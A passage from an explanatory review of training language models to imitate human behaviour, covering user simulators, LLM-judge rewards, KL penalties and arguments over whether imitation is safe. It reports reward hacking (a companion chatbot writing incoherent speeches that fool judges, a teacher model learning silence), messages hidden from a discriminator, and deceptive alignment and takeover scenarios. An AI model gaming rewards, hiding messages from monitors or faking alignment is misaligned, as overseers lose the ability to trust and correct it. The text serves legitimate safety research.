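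GPT-5 flagged the failures in both kinds of session. A person who checked 100 real sessions agreed with only 45% of the failures it flagged. Using the same labeller for both kinds may cancel out some of its errors, but the correlation is between two sets of GPT-5's labels, many of which a person would dispute.

The paper also replicates a live test of three chatbots given training meant to reduce their failures. In simulation, failures rose significantly for all three. With real users, they rose significantly for one, rose slightly for another and fell slightly for the third. Zhu and colleagues describe the trends as consistent, but the third chatbot's failures rose in simulation and fell with real users. They used the fine-tuned simulator for this test, so the result isn't evidence about the adversarial rounds.

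Some of the flaws that the rounds repaired may have come from the starting model. Zhu and his co-authors fine-tuned an assistant, and in the UserLM-8b experiments, simulators trained from an assistant were worse than those trained from a base model. The fine-tuned simulator's phrases became less varied when the training data grew from 40,000 sessions to 160,000.

### Signs of trouble

If the discriminator is almost perfect from the start, the rewards may carry little information. With a reward of 1 or 0, for example, every reply gets 0 and the model can't learn which one was better. The discriminator may be relying on something unrelated to how the simulated user writes. When UserLM-2.0 showed its discriminator both sides of the conversation, it could separate real from simulated perfectly because the assistants in the two sets had different styles. Showing it only the user's messages solved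 this, but such a discriminator can't check whether a message responds to what the assistant has just said.

The model may also swing back and forth between rounds. Suppose the model that answers apologies has overshot and now says "all good" 99% of the time. A retrained discriminator gives "all good" a reward of −0.91 and "no worries" +4.09, and a large enough update sends the model too far the other way. Keeping old examples in the discriminator's training data, as was done for UserLM-2.0, discourages a return to earlier mistakes, but the log-odds then compare P with a mixture of past and present models rather than with Q alone. DIAL uses only the latest simulator's sessions, which keeps the comparison exact but leaves the discriminator without examples of earlier mistakes.

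DIAL's scores also fluctuated slightly, and MAUVE and the failure-rate correlation peaked in round two. A developer should therefore save the model from every round and choose among them using a measure that wasn't part of the reward. For UserLM-2.0, the researchers considered only versions that covered the task well enough, and compared their spread of message lengths and turn counts with that of real conversations.

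Another sign is a vocabulary that narrows over time, which the developer can track by comparing the share of distinct phrases in the model's replies with the share in human replies. Retraining the discriminator corrects the overuse of certain replies, because their η falls. It does little for replies that the model has stopped producing, since the model can only be rewarded for replies it produces. Fine-tuning on human replies, as in the 2017 system, can bring them back.

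Adversarial training can widen a simulator's vocabulary rather than narrow it, as it did in DIAL. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their simulator on MultiWOZ, a set of booking and travel conversations, and stopped after one pass through the data because further passes made it repeat identical sentences. Three adversarial rounds then raised the share of distinct two-word phrases from 0.106 to 0.211, close to the human 0.229. MAUVE, which measures how closely the distribution of generated text matches that of human text, rose from 0.137 to only 0.390 out of 1, so the simulator was still far from human even though its vocabulary was nearly as varied.

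## Rewarding replies that a language-model judge takes for human

A developer can prompt a general language model to judge whether a reply looks human, instead of training a discriminator. This LLM judge needs no labelled examples and can read a user's whole history. The rest of the training loop stays the same. The developer can also ask the judge a different question, such as whether a stronger model wrote the reply.

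The judge stays fixed while the model changes, so it doesn't lower its score for a reply that the model has started to overuse.

### Why a fixed judge doesn't define a divergence

For a given context, let r(y) be the average reward that the judge gives reply y. If the judge compares each reply with a real one, r(y) is the average over the real replies that people might have given. Training then maximises

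Σ Q(y) r(y).

This is a weighted average of fixed scores, so it is linear in the model's probabilities. Moving 1% of probability from a reply that scores 0.5 to one that scores 0.6 always adds 0.001, however often the model already gives the second reply. The average is highest when all the probability is on the top-scoring reply, or on several tied for the top. The log-odds reward from a retrained discriminator avoids this concentration because it falls as Q(y) rises.

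*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues that a language model trained only to maximize reward will collapse onto a single reply, whatever the reward. The paper distinguishes this collapse from reward hacking and poor exploration, because a single reply is still the best solution when the reward is correct and the model has tried every reply.

In the apology example, 60% of people answer "no worries" and 40% "all good". Suppose a judge sees the model's reply beside a real one and rates from 1 to 7 how likely it is that the model's reply is the human one. It gives 4 when the replies are the same, 5 when the model's is the more common of the two and 3 when it is the less common. A model that always says "no worries" then averages 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. "All good" averages 3.4, so a model that copies the human proportions averages 0.6 × 4.4 + 0.4 × 3.4 =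 4.0. Training on these ratings favours the model that always says "no worries", even though the judge is right that a person is more likely to say it.

The perfect mimic must average 4.0 if swapping the two replies always turns a 5 into a 3, a 6 into a 2, and so on. Then either some human reply averages more than 4, and the model can raise its score by overusing it, or every human reply averages exactly 4, and their proportions don't affect the model's score. So training with a fixed judge can teach a model to avoid replies that nobody would send, but it can't teach the 60:40 split.

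Developers usually add a KL penalty. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) points out that the reward then depends on the model's own probabilities, so the objective is no longer an ordinary expected reward. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training with the penalty only tilts the reference model towards high-reward replies. The result therefore matches P only if the reference model already did and the judge scores all replies equally.

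### Turing-RL

Wang and colleagues call their method for simulating individual users Turing-RL. The reward depends on whether a language-model judge can tell the real user's message from the simulator's.

Qwen3-8B, a small assistant with eight billion parameters, was trained separately on chat data from 1,288 PRISM participants and on Reddit data from 1,282 users of 14 forums. Data from 128 of the PRISM participants and two whole forums were held out for testing.

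Training began with supervised fine-tuning. For each real message, Qwen3-8B wrote a short account of what might have led the user to send it, without giving away the wording. The simulator learned to produce this reasoning and then the message. Reinforcement learning followed, on different users:

1. The simulator reads the user's earlier conversations, a summary of their habits and the current conversation, and writes four candidate messages.
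2. The judge, a 397-billion-parameter model called Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, sees the user's history, the current conversation and two messages in random order, one real and one generated.
3. It rates from 1 to 7 which of them the user wrote. A score of 1 means definitely the real one, 4 means it can't tell, and 7 means definitely the generated one.
4. The score s becomes the reward (min(s, 5) − 1)/6.
5. Training makes the candidates that beat the average of their group of four more likely.

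The judge follows a long marking scheme. Each message can earn up to one point for responding to the right thing, one for pursuing a goal this user might have, and one for matching the user's style. The judge deducts points for faults such as copying from the history or sounding like an assistant, and the prompt lists giveaways such as "let's break this down" and too many dashes. The gap between the two totals determines the score.

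In one training example, a chatbot explained where rain comes from and offered to say more about the water cycle. The real user replied "is it safe to drink the rain", and the simulator wrote "What is the water cycle?" The simulator's question followed more directly from the offer, but this user typed in lower case and often left out question marks. The judge gave the real message 2.8 points and the simulator's 2.0, which made the score 3 and the reward 0.33.

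### The cap and the length penalty

Wang and colleagues capped the judge's score at 5 because of reward hacking in preliminary runs, where the judge rated some generated messages as substantially more human than the real ones. If all four candidates score 5 or above, they get equal rewards from the judge, so its score doesn't push training toward the most extreme one. The cap also favours reliable messages. A message that scores 7 half the time and 3 the other half averages 5 without the cap and 4 with it.

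But a 5 still means that the judge rates the generated message as more likely to be the human one. A message that the judge can't distinguish from the real one gets 0.5, and one that scores a quarter of a point higher on the marking scheme gets 0.67. The simulator is therefore still rewarded for seeming more human than the person. Lowering the cap to 4 would remove that bonus but wouldn't solve the problem of the fixed judge. In the apology example, "no worries" would average 4.0 and "all good" 3.4, so training would still favour always sending "no worries".

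A separate penalty discourages messages that are much longer or shorter than the real one. In chat, there is no penalty if the message is between 0.6 and 1.4 times as long as the user's. If the user wrote 10 tokens, the penalty is 0.10 for a 21-token message and 0.20 for a 3-token message. This blocks the simplest form of reward hacking, which is writing longer and longer messages. It probably also makes lengths less varied, because a simulator that can't see the real message can best avoid the penalty by aiming for a middling length.

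The KL penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model was very weak, with a weight of 0.001. At the theoretical optimum, one extra point from the judge would multiply a message's odds by about 10⁷², eliminating the original variety. Training stopped long before that, after about 100 batches, which probably preserved more variety than the penalty did.

### What a win rate above one half means

Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people to test the simulators. Each participant read a user's history and a new conversation, then guessed which of two messages the user had written. Each percentage below is the share of 600 judgements in which people chose the generated message, with a 95% margin of error of about five or six percentage points.

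| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning, then a similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning, then the Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

The Reddit results most clearly support using a judge. People could often spot the fine-tuned simulator, and the Turing reward raised the simulator's win rate to 50% (p = 0.0095). The similarity reward, where a judge scores how well a message covers the content of the real one, did just as well. The Reddit questions were also harder, taking participants an average of 73 seconds each compared with 51 for chat, so some may have been guessing.

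On chat, the Turing reward beat fine-tuning alone (p = 0.044) and the similarity reward (p = 0.022). These results are more fragile because a standard correction for four comparisons would require p to be below 0.0125. Only the Reddit result against fine-tuning meets that threshold.

A simulator that nobody can tell from the user would score 50%, so the other two simulators came closer to being indistinguishable than the one whose 57% Wang and colleagues treat as the best result on chat. Someone who knew that the judgments favored that simulator could reverse them and be right 57% of the time.

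A model can get a win rate above one half by losing variety. In the apology example, suppose raters always pick the more common reply and guess when the two replies are the same. A model that always says "no worries" wins half of the 60% of cases where the person also said it, and all of the other 40%, for a win rate of 70%. A model that matches P wins 50%. Real users make odd jumps, such as the one about drinking rain, and a rater may reasonably think a more predictable message is more likely to come from a real user.

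Nobody knows whether the Turing reward made the messages in Turing-RL less varied, because the evaluation used one generated message per context and didn't measure variety. A developer could check by generating twenty messages for each context and comparing their variety with that of the fine-tuned simulator's messages. If the reward did reduce variety, an assistant tested on the simulator would be tested with too few simulated users who change the subject.

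A win rate of 50% doesn't prove success either, because a simulator could be obviously artificial in half the conversations and more convincing than the real user in the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a second judge, identified the real user at least as accurately as people did in most of the comparisons. Its scores also put Turing-RL first in both domains, but it used the same marking scheme as the training judge, so the human test is the more independent evidence.

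### Echo-N1

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that a prompted judge failed badly when they were building a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot for the start-up NatureSelect. Their model plays the assistant's side of the conversation. The judge's prompt described signs of human writing, such as coherence and authentic emotion, and asked whether a person or an AI had written a text. The reward was 1 for "human" and 0 otherwise.

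The reward kept rising while the chatbot's writing became stranger. One of the texts denounces secular morality, calls the reader a hero and a light, and ends "you, my light, you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as human with 95% confidence. Its explanation was that the repetition and broken phrases showed a person overcome by emotion.

Zhang and colleagues collected such texts to test judges and trained two judges of their own. One is given only the reply, and the other is also given the conversation. The table shows how often each judge was right.

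| Judge | Ordinary test | Texts that had fooled a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | 50.7% | 32.3% |
| Trained, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained, with the conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The prompted judges did no better on the ordinary test than random guessing would if half the texts were human. These models are now more than a year old, and their successors may do better.

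The trained judge that was given only the reply failed as a reward, despite looking like the best choice in the table. The chatbot learned to write natural-sounding sentences that didn't make sense in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the judge that was also given the conversation, even though it missed more than two thirds of the texts that the earlier judge had mistaken for human. They had trained it partly on examples in which they swapped the last user messages of two conversations, so that it would check whether replies fitted.

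A judge's accuracy on old hacks is evidently a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, because training selects for new ones. The low score may also somewhat understate the accuracy of the judge that was kept, if the collected texts came without the conversations it had learned to use.

The published scores do not clearly show a benefit from the replacement. On the human-likeness part of CharacterEval, a role-play benchmark, the starting model scored 2.85, the fine-tuned version 3.08 and the final chatbot 3.12. Most of the gain came from fine-tuning, and even the last 0.04 may not be due to the human-likeness judge, because the final stage also included a reward for empathy.

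### Why judges worked in one study and failed in others

Turing-RL's results seem to contradict those of Gandhi and colleagues, whose judge-trained models never beat the real reply. The three studies differ in almost everything:

| | Gandhi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, first judge | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the judge | How similar and complete is the reply? | Did a person write this text? | Which message did this user write? |
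| Real reply shown | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge | 3 billion parameters | Prompted frontier model | 397 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuned on human replies first | No | Not stated | Yes |
| Limits on the reward | Filters and, in some runs, a length reward | None stated | Cap and length penalty |
| Data | DailyDialog | Companion chats | PRISM and Reddit |
| Outcome | Reward hacking | Reward hacking | Win rates of 57% and 50% |

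The question put to the judge has far too little effect to explain the gap between 0% and 50%, even though a similar reply isn't necessarily a humanlike one. Wang and colleagues also trained a simulator on similarity, with the same starting model and data, and it won 50% on chat and 52% on Reddit. Switching to the Turing question raised the chat figure by seven points and lowered the Reddit figure by two.

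The details of the similarity score may matter more. Gandhi and colleagues' score favoured long replies, while the one Wang and colleagues used deducted points for unsupported additions and gave zero to messages that sounded like an assistant's answer. Similarity rewards can therefore work, at least with a large judge and a fine-tuned starting model.

A stronger judge probably helps, since Gandhi and colleagues' models fooled Claude Opus 4.5 less easily. But strength alone isn't enough, because prompted frontier models accepted the text about secular morality. In that setup, the judge saw each text on its own, whereas Wang and colleagues' judge could compare each message with the real one and with the user's history. In Zhang and colleagues' separate experiment on their empathy reward, comparing replies with a reference answer delayed reward hacking from about 3,000 training samples to about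 4,000 but didn't prevent it.

Starting from a fine-tuned model should also help, since a simulator that already writes like a user will seldom produce the replies with several bracketed alternatives that the judge rewards by mistake. But fine-tuning didn't stop UserLM-2.0 from exploiting its frozen discriminator. The amount of training also differed. Gandhi and colleagues ran 800 steps and Wang and colleagues about 100 batches, so Turing-RL might look worse if it ran for longer.

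The two studies also got different results with hidden reasoning, the alternative to a judge. Gandhi and colleagues got their best results with it, but Wang and colleagues' simplified version scored below Turing-RL with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Wang and colleagues didn't include that version in the human test.

No study has changed these factors one at a time. A useful start would be to repeat Turing-RL with a three-billion-parameter judge and everything else unchanged, then with the large judge but no fine-tuning. Running both for 800 steps would also show whether the cap prevents reward hacking or only delays it.

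## Using closeness to human behaviour as a safeguard

The methods described so far train a model to resemble people. Developers can also train a model on some other reward and limit how far its behaviour can move from human behaviour. They hope this will stop the model from raising its reward in ways no person would, as the companion chatbot did with its strange speeches about heroes and light.

### The KL penalty and its optimum

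Let r(y) be the reward for reply y, and let Q_ref be the reference model's distribution. With a KL penalty of weight β, training maximises

J(Q) = Σ Q(y) r(y) − β KL(Q‖Q_ref).

Each nat of divergence from the reference therefore costs β units of reward. Writing out the KL and combining the two sums gives

J(Q) = −β Σ Q(y) ln[Q(y) / (Q_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))].

The expression under Q(y) doesn't sum to one over all replies. Call its sum Z, and divide by Z to get a proper distribution, Q\*(y) = Q_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Then

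J(Q) = β ln Z − β KL(Q‖Q\*).

Z doesn't depend on the model being trained, so J is highest when the remaining KL is zero, which happens only when Q equals Q\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for any β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the result as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Training with a KL penalty therefore also minimises a divergence, but its target is Q\* rather than P.

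Suppose the reference gives each reply as often as the people in the three-reply example do. The rewards are 1 for a helpful answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. With β at 0.5, the three products are 0.3 × e² = 2.22, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.2 × e⁻² = 0.03. Dividing each by their sum, 2.74, gives the last row of the table.

| | Helpful | "I don't know" | Wrong | KL from the reference |
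|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| β = 2 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 0.06 |
| β = 0.5 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.59 |

The penalty doesn't correct a bad reward. If raters can't tell wrong answers from helpful ones and give both a reward of 1, the model answers wrongly 35% of the time at β = 0.5 and 25% at β = 2, compared with 20% for humans. The penalty does guarantee that a reply the reference never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward, and most of the safety argument depends on this guarantee.

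The formula describes the model at the end of training, but developers may stop before then. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the reference. At the same distance, a model trained with the penalty can score higher on the measured reward than one stopped early, without doing better at what the reward is meant to represent.

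In current assistants, the reference model is usually one that developers have already fine-tuned to behave as an assistant, as InstructGPT's was. If that model answers every message with a sympathetic paragraph and five tips, the penalty for diverging from it preserves that pattern. Arguments that human behaviour is safe may therefore not apply to these assistants.

### Learning from users' reactions

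Some early dialogue experiments used a reference much closer to human conversation. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained more than 40 small chatbots on film dialogue and Reddit threads and put them online. They collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply, then calculated rewards from users' reactions, including the sentiment of the user's next message, how much the user typed and how many times they wrote "ha". The chatbot also earned rewards for asking questions and for staying close to the user's meaning.

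The model learned from a fixed log of conversations, without talking to anyone during training. That makes reward hacking more likely, because the model may greatly overestimate the reward for a reply that isn't in the log and has no way to correct the error. The researchers therefore penalised its KL divergence from a model trained on human dialogue.

Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and filled each reply to the 30-token limit, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Ninety crowdworkers rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales. The ordinary version's ratings added up to 11.9, while the three versions with the penalty had totals between 14.0 and 14.7.

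A footnote in the paper adds that training improved users' reactions, compared with the reference model, but not the quality ratings. The follow-up experiment makes this clearer. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, used 45,179 pairs and 80 new raters:

| Chatbot | Total rating | Diversity rating | Positive reactions (standardised) |
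|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, no reinforcement learning | 16.03 | 4.05 | −0.04 |
| With the penalty, first version | 12.18 | 2.65 | 0.10 |
| With the penalty, second version | 11.30 | 2.30 | 0.25 |
| Without the penalty | 8.70 | 1.15 | 0.01 |

The penalty prevented much of the damage, but users still preferred the chatbot trained without reinforcement learning. They reacted more warmly to the chatbots trained with it but rated them lower, so warm reactions were a poor measure of a good conversation. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small log led the models to repeat the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards. A version rewarded only for avoiding repetition scored 15.48, close to the reference. The models were small recurrent networks trained on a limited log, so the ratings are weak evidence of how much a modern assistant would lose.

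### Why a small divergence can permit inhuman conduct

A better reward would help, but designers can't expect to write a perfect one. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether the penalty would still protect people if the reward were flawed and the model very capable. They assume a favourable case, in which the reference model has learned from people who can be trusted to avoid the outcome in question.

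Even then, training controls the wrong divergences. Fine-tuning keeps KL(people‖reference) small and the penalty keeps KL(model‖reference) small, but safety depends on KL(model‖people), which the other two don't limit. Suppose people never do some harmful thing, but the reference gives it a probability of 1%. KL(people‖reference) is then only 0.01 nats. If the model does the harmful thing 20% of the time, KL(model‖reference) is 0.43 nats and KL(model‖people) is infinite.

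An imitator might well give such an act a 1% probability, because it can't be sure what people would do in a situation unlike anything in its data. Cohen and colleagues study this using Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that no computer can run in full. It considers every computable explanation of the data and halves an explanation's starting weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it.

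Two explanations of human behaviour can fit all existing data perfectly and still differ about the future. In one, people continue to act as they always have. In the other, they act the same way until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever maximises the reward. The second is less likely only because it takes longer to describe. If the extra description took 20 bits, the second explanation would have about a millionth of the weight of the first. A model that switched to maximising reward after the event would then diverge from the reference by at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, in total, however long it continued.

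A real description of the event, the reward and the search for a good plan would take more than 20 bits, but it could still be short because "maximise this sum" is simpler to describe than actual human conduct. The theorem shows that for any unprecedented event, some policy gets close to the highest possible reward with a divergence limited by the length of such a description.

More data helps surprisingly little. The trigger has to be an event that doesn't happen in the data, so adding data means it must be more complex. But the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are missing from their enormous datasets.

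Changing the divergence doesn't fix the problem. Under a limit on total variation, only the actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A finite KL divergence from the people themselves would at least rule out anything they never do, but the reference only approximates them, so a finite KL divergence from it doesn't guarantee this.

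### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral-8x7B, a base model then close to the state of the art, play a student. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher and was rewarded for each student reply with a sentiment score between 0 and 1. The researchers limited the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. They had first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but either the teacher never learned a rewarding strategy, or it learned one and the penalty no longer restrained it.

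When allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. Empty turns are also short, so more of them fit into 256 tokens. The first few silences used much of the allowed divergence, but after them the base model assigned further silence a high probability, so each one added very little. With 10 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the transcripts and rated the untrained base model's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time, and above the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

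Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total KL allowance, even though the average KL per token was lower. A developer who monitors only the per-token average could therefore miss a lasting change in behaviour, so the total over a conversation is safer to monitor.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that the teacher was further from people than from the base model. A total divergence of 10 nats lets a model always do something that the reference does once in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰), and they doubt that even one teaching conversation in 22,000 consists of repeated silence. That may be true of classrooms, but Mixtral, the base model, learned from a much wider range of text. Worksheets and broken transcripts contain speaker labels with nothing after them, so Mixtral could be roughly right about how often such text occurs. On that reading, the penalty still failed,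 but the experiment mainly shows the danger of using web text as a trusted demonstrator and is weaker evidence about uncertainty in an imitator.

The researchers don't claim to have confirmed the theorem. They say the base model and the reinforcement learning were too weak for that, and that the simplicity of silence didn't come from its being optimal, as it would in the theory. The experiment does support the claim that reinforcement learning can lead a model to adopt a simple behaviour that the reference rarely shows but doesn't rule out.

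### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, they propose a reference that never overestimates how likely people are to take an action. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them.

Suppose two explanations of how people respond remain plausible. Under the first, people answer helpfully 30% of the time, say "I don't know" 50% of the time and answer wrongly 20% of the time. Under the second, the figures are 35%, 65% and 0%. The cautious imitator uses the lower figure for each response, which gives 30%, 50% and 0%. These add up to 80%, and the other 20% of the time it asks a human what to do. It never answers wrongly itself, because people never do under the second explanation.

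If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator assigns each action a probability no higher than the human probability. A model's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL divergence from people. This solves the problem shown in the theorem, because a limit on divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from people.

The method requires someone to be available to answer the imitator's questions, and the imitator may have to stop when nobody is. It also requires that the true explanation of human behaviour be among those considered, and that the developer set the threshold for "plausible" low enough to keep it there. A lower threshold also keeps more wrong explanations, so the imitator asks more often.

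The design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which proves that the cubes of the probabilities of requesting help have a finite sum. Requests therefore become rarer over time, but they may never stop. For example, a request probability of t^(−0.4) at step t would satisfy the guarantee, and the imitator would still ask about 6,600 times in the first million steps.

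Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of explanations. Such models could all share the same blind spot, however, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on them where a mistake could be catastrophic.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, approach the same problem through the reward. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent considers a very large negative reward possible. An agent used to high rewards therefore risks losing a lot by trying an untested scheme. When the value it predicts falls below a threshold, it hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent won't trigger any sufficiently simple event before a mentor has. This addresses the unprecedented events that the 2024 theorem relies on, though again for an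 idealised agent.

### Training only to imitate

Since the danger in these arguments comes from maximising a reward for results in the world, another option is to drop that reward and train the model only to act like a person. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made an early proposal of this kind in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. He was worried about systems that are persuasive enough to manipulate their users but can't yet imitate them.

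His procedure adds one rule to adversarial training. A discriminator guesses whether the human or the model performed a task, and the model tries to pass as the human. The human also tries to pass as the model, but must still complete the task every time. In the terms used for the other methods, P and Q now move towards each other.

Suppose the human explains things with good jokes, and the model can only write bad ones. An ordinary discriminator would learn to use good jokes to identify the human's text, and the model would still be unable to write them. Under Christiano's rule, the human would leave out the jokes and write a plain explanation that the model can learn to match.

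Christiano argues that this process is safe because only the human in it optimises for consequences in the world. The human is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so a discriminator that can recognise a catastrophic action would attribute it to the model, and the model would learn to avoid it. In use, most actions would go ahead unchecked. Occasionally the system would pause before acting, the human would choose an action independently, and the discriminator would compare it with the model's.

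This safeguard depends on the discriminator noticing the differences that matter. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, describes how the discriminator might fail. In its example, people send photos of cat drawings, and the model sends similar photos with messages hidden in them. If the discriminator can't find the messages, training won't remove them.

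The page's alternative, called *retrodiction*, scores the model on the probability it gives to the human's actual answer, as supervised fine-tuning does. A model that hides a message in every picture gives the human's clean picture a low probability, so it scores poorly. The page's conclusion that this method has no problem with hidden messages is too strong, because a model that hides one in 1% of its pictures and otherwise matches people loses only 0.01 nats. Christiano's discriminator would penalise even rare messages, but only if it could detect them.

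Retrodiction also has drawbacks. Like the fine-tuning loss, the score doesn't show whether a model is bad in absolute terms. By contrast, if people always solve a Sudoku and the model never does, a discriminator can catch the model by checking the answers. According to the page, some behaviour may also be easy to imitate even though there is no efficient way to calculate its probability. This is no longer much of a problem for ordinary language models, which calculate a probability for every token they write. It is still a problem for models that reason before replying, because nobody can calculate their reply probabilities exactly.

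### Whether a good imitator could be dangerous

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives the most direct argument for imitation as a safe target. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had it. A model that gained such control and then accepted extinction would be easy to tell from any human, so it would be a very poor imitator, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate people well.

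An obvious objection is that nobody has taken total control because nobody has been able to. History is therefore weak evidence of what people would do with that power, and some would surely use it. The argument still partly holds, because a faithful imitator of people who can't devise a plan for taking total control wouldn't devise one either, and most tyrants want living subjects. But the argument is about extinction, so it is less reassuring about an imitator that behaves like a tyrant or an ordinary swindler.

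Cohen and Hutter reply to six published objections, several of which suppose that something inside the imitator might pursue its own goals. The best known adapts an argument by Hubinger and his co-authors about deceptive alignment. Training might produce a network with a goal-directed part that knows it is being trained. That part could make the network imitate people perfectly so that training doesn't change it, then pursue its own goal after deployment. The network would have the same loss as an honest imitator, so developers couldn't tell the two apart from the data.

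Cohen and Hutter give two main reasons to doubt this. First, training scores each prediction separately, so a goal-directed part of the network has no need to treat its outputs as affecting anything beyond the current calculation. Second, during training that part would only approve the predictions of whatever part simulates people. A constant "yes" would do this equally well, so training should gradually remove the goal-directed part or put it to better use. They acknowledge that this second argument depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

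Language models learn about AI training and deployment because the text they predict covers both. Cohen and Hutter would answer that knowing about the outside world is different from treating one's own calculations as a way to change it. Whether a large network learns the first without the second is an empirical question, and their essay includes no experiments.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, worried that an imitator might learn the rule "achieve this goal as well as possible" instead of "achieve this goal as a person would", because the first may be simpler. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to explain all of its data, and even the most careful human effort looks nothing like optimal planning. Their reply is convincing for situations the data covers. But Cohen and colleagues themselves argue that an imitator should be reluctant to rule out simple behaviour in new situations.

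The two positions are compatible because an imitator on its own seldom acts on its unlikely explanations. If the explanation that involves maximising reward has a millionth of the weight, an imitator that samples its behaviour has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of starting to maximise reward after the triggering event. Reinforcement learning can make this nearly certain. Even a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be too high for a system that millions of people use, so the safety of pure imitation depends on how long the unlikely explanations are. If they were several hundred bits long, the chance would be negligible.

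Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made two of the other objections. One is that a model able to simulate people's planning must itself be able to plan, and could use that ability to take control. Cohen and Hutter respond that this would be human planning, "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", and that producing a plan inside a simulation doesn't carry it out. The other, which he made earlier, is that accurate prediction requires choices about what to think about, and that whatever makes those choices might seize resources to predict better. They reply, much as in their first answer on deceptive alignment, that a part that directs attention only needs to model how its choices affect the current calculation.

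The remaining two objections are more speculative, and Cohen and Hutter note that the people who raised them don't think their scenarios are likely. Christiano imagined a predictor concluding that intelligent beings elsewhere had broadcast its data and might later insert harmful "mistakes". Cohen and Hutter answer that the data can be explained more simply without such beings. The essayist Gwern Branwen imagined a model that takes itself to be a character in a story about an AI conquering the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that if the model continued the story as a human author would, it could describe the conquest but not supply a working plan, because human authors don't have one.

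Even if every reply succeeds, the essay doesn't show that current assistants are safe, since developers train them by reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Cohen and Hutter themselves distinguish the two, and want regulators to treat imitators more leniently than systems that plan for the long term.

### The human ceiling

The main practical drawback is that a perfect imitator can do only what the people it imitates can do. Most people would refuse or get it wrong if asked to multiply two ten-digit numbers in a chat, and a faithful imitator would do the same. Christiano's procedure is more restrictive, because the model can learn a task only if the human can also do it in a way that looks like the model. For example, a model that can only crawl would learn nothing from a human who can only walk.

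Christiano proposes letting the human use AI assistants. A new model then imitates the human and assistants working together, since together they may do better than the human alone. That model can assist the human in the next round. He is less certain how often this would work than he is about a similar scheme based on human approval. The safety argument also weakens with each round, because there is no record of how people behave with assistants that haven't been built yet.

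A KL limit lets a model depart further from the reference than strict imitation does. Generating 100 replies from the reference and keeping the best gives a distribution at most 3.6 nats from the reference, so even a fairly small KL limit can allow an average performer to become an exceptional one. Cohen and colleagues expect their cautious imitator to permit "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible performance.

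Excellent behaviour and misconduct can diverge equally from the reference model. A divergence limit of 10 nats lets a model always do something the reference does once in 22,000 tries, whether that is giving an unusually clear explanation or, when playing a teacher, staying silent. The reward determines which of these the model learns.

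## Whether sounding more human makes an assistant more helpful

A developer can test whether sounding more human makes an assistant more helpful by training or selecting one version for likeness to people and comparing it with another version. The comparison should use a measure that doesn't itself reward likeness, such as the share of factual questions answered correctly or the share of users who finish a task. Ratings of how natural a reply sounds are unsuitable because a model that imitates people well will score well on them even if it doesn't help users.

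### Meena, LaMDA and InstructGPT

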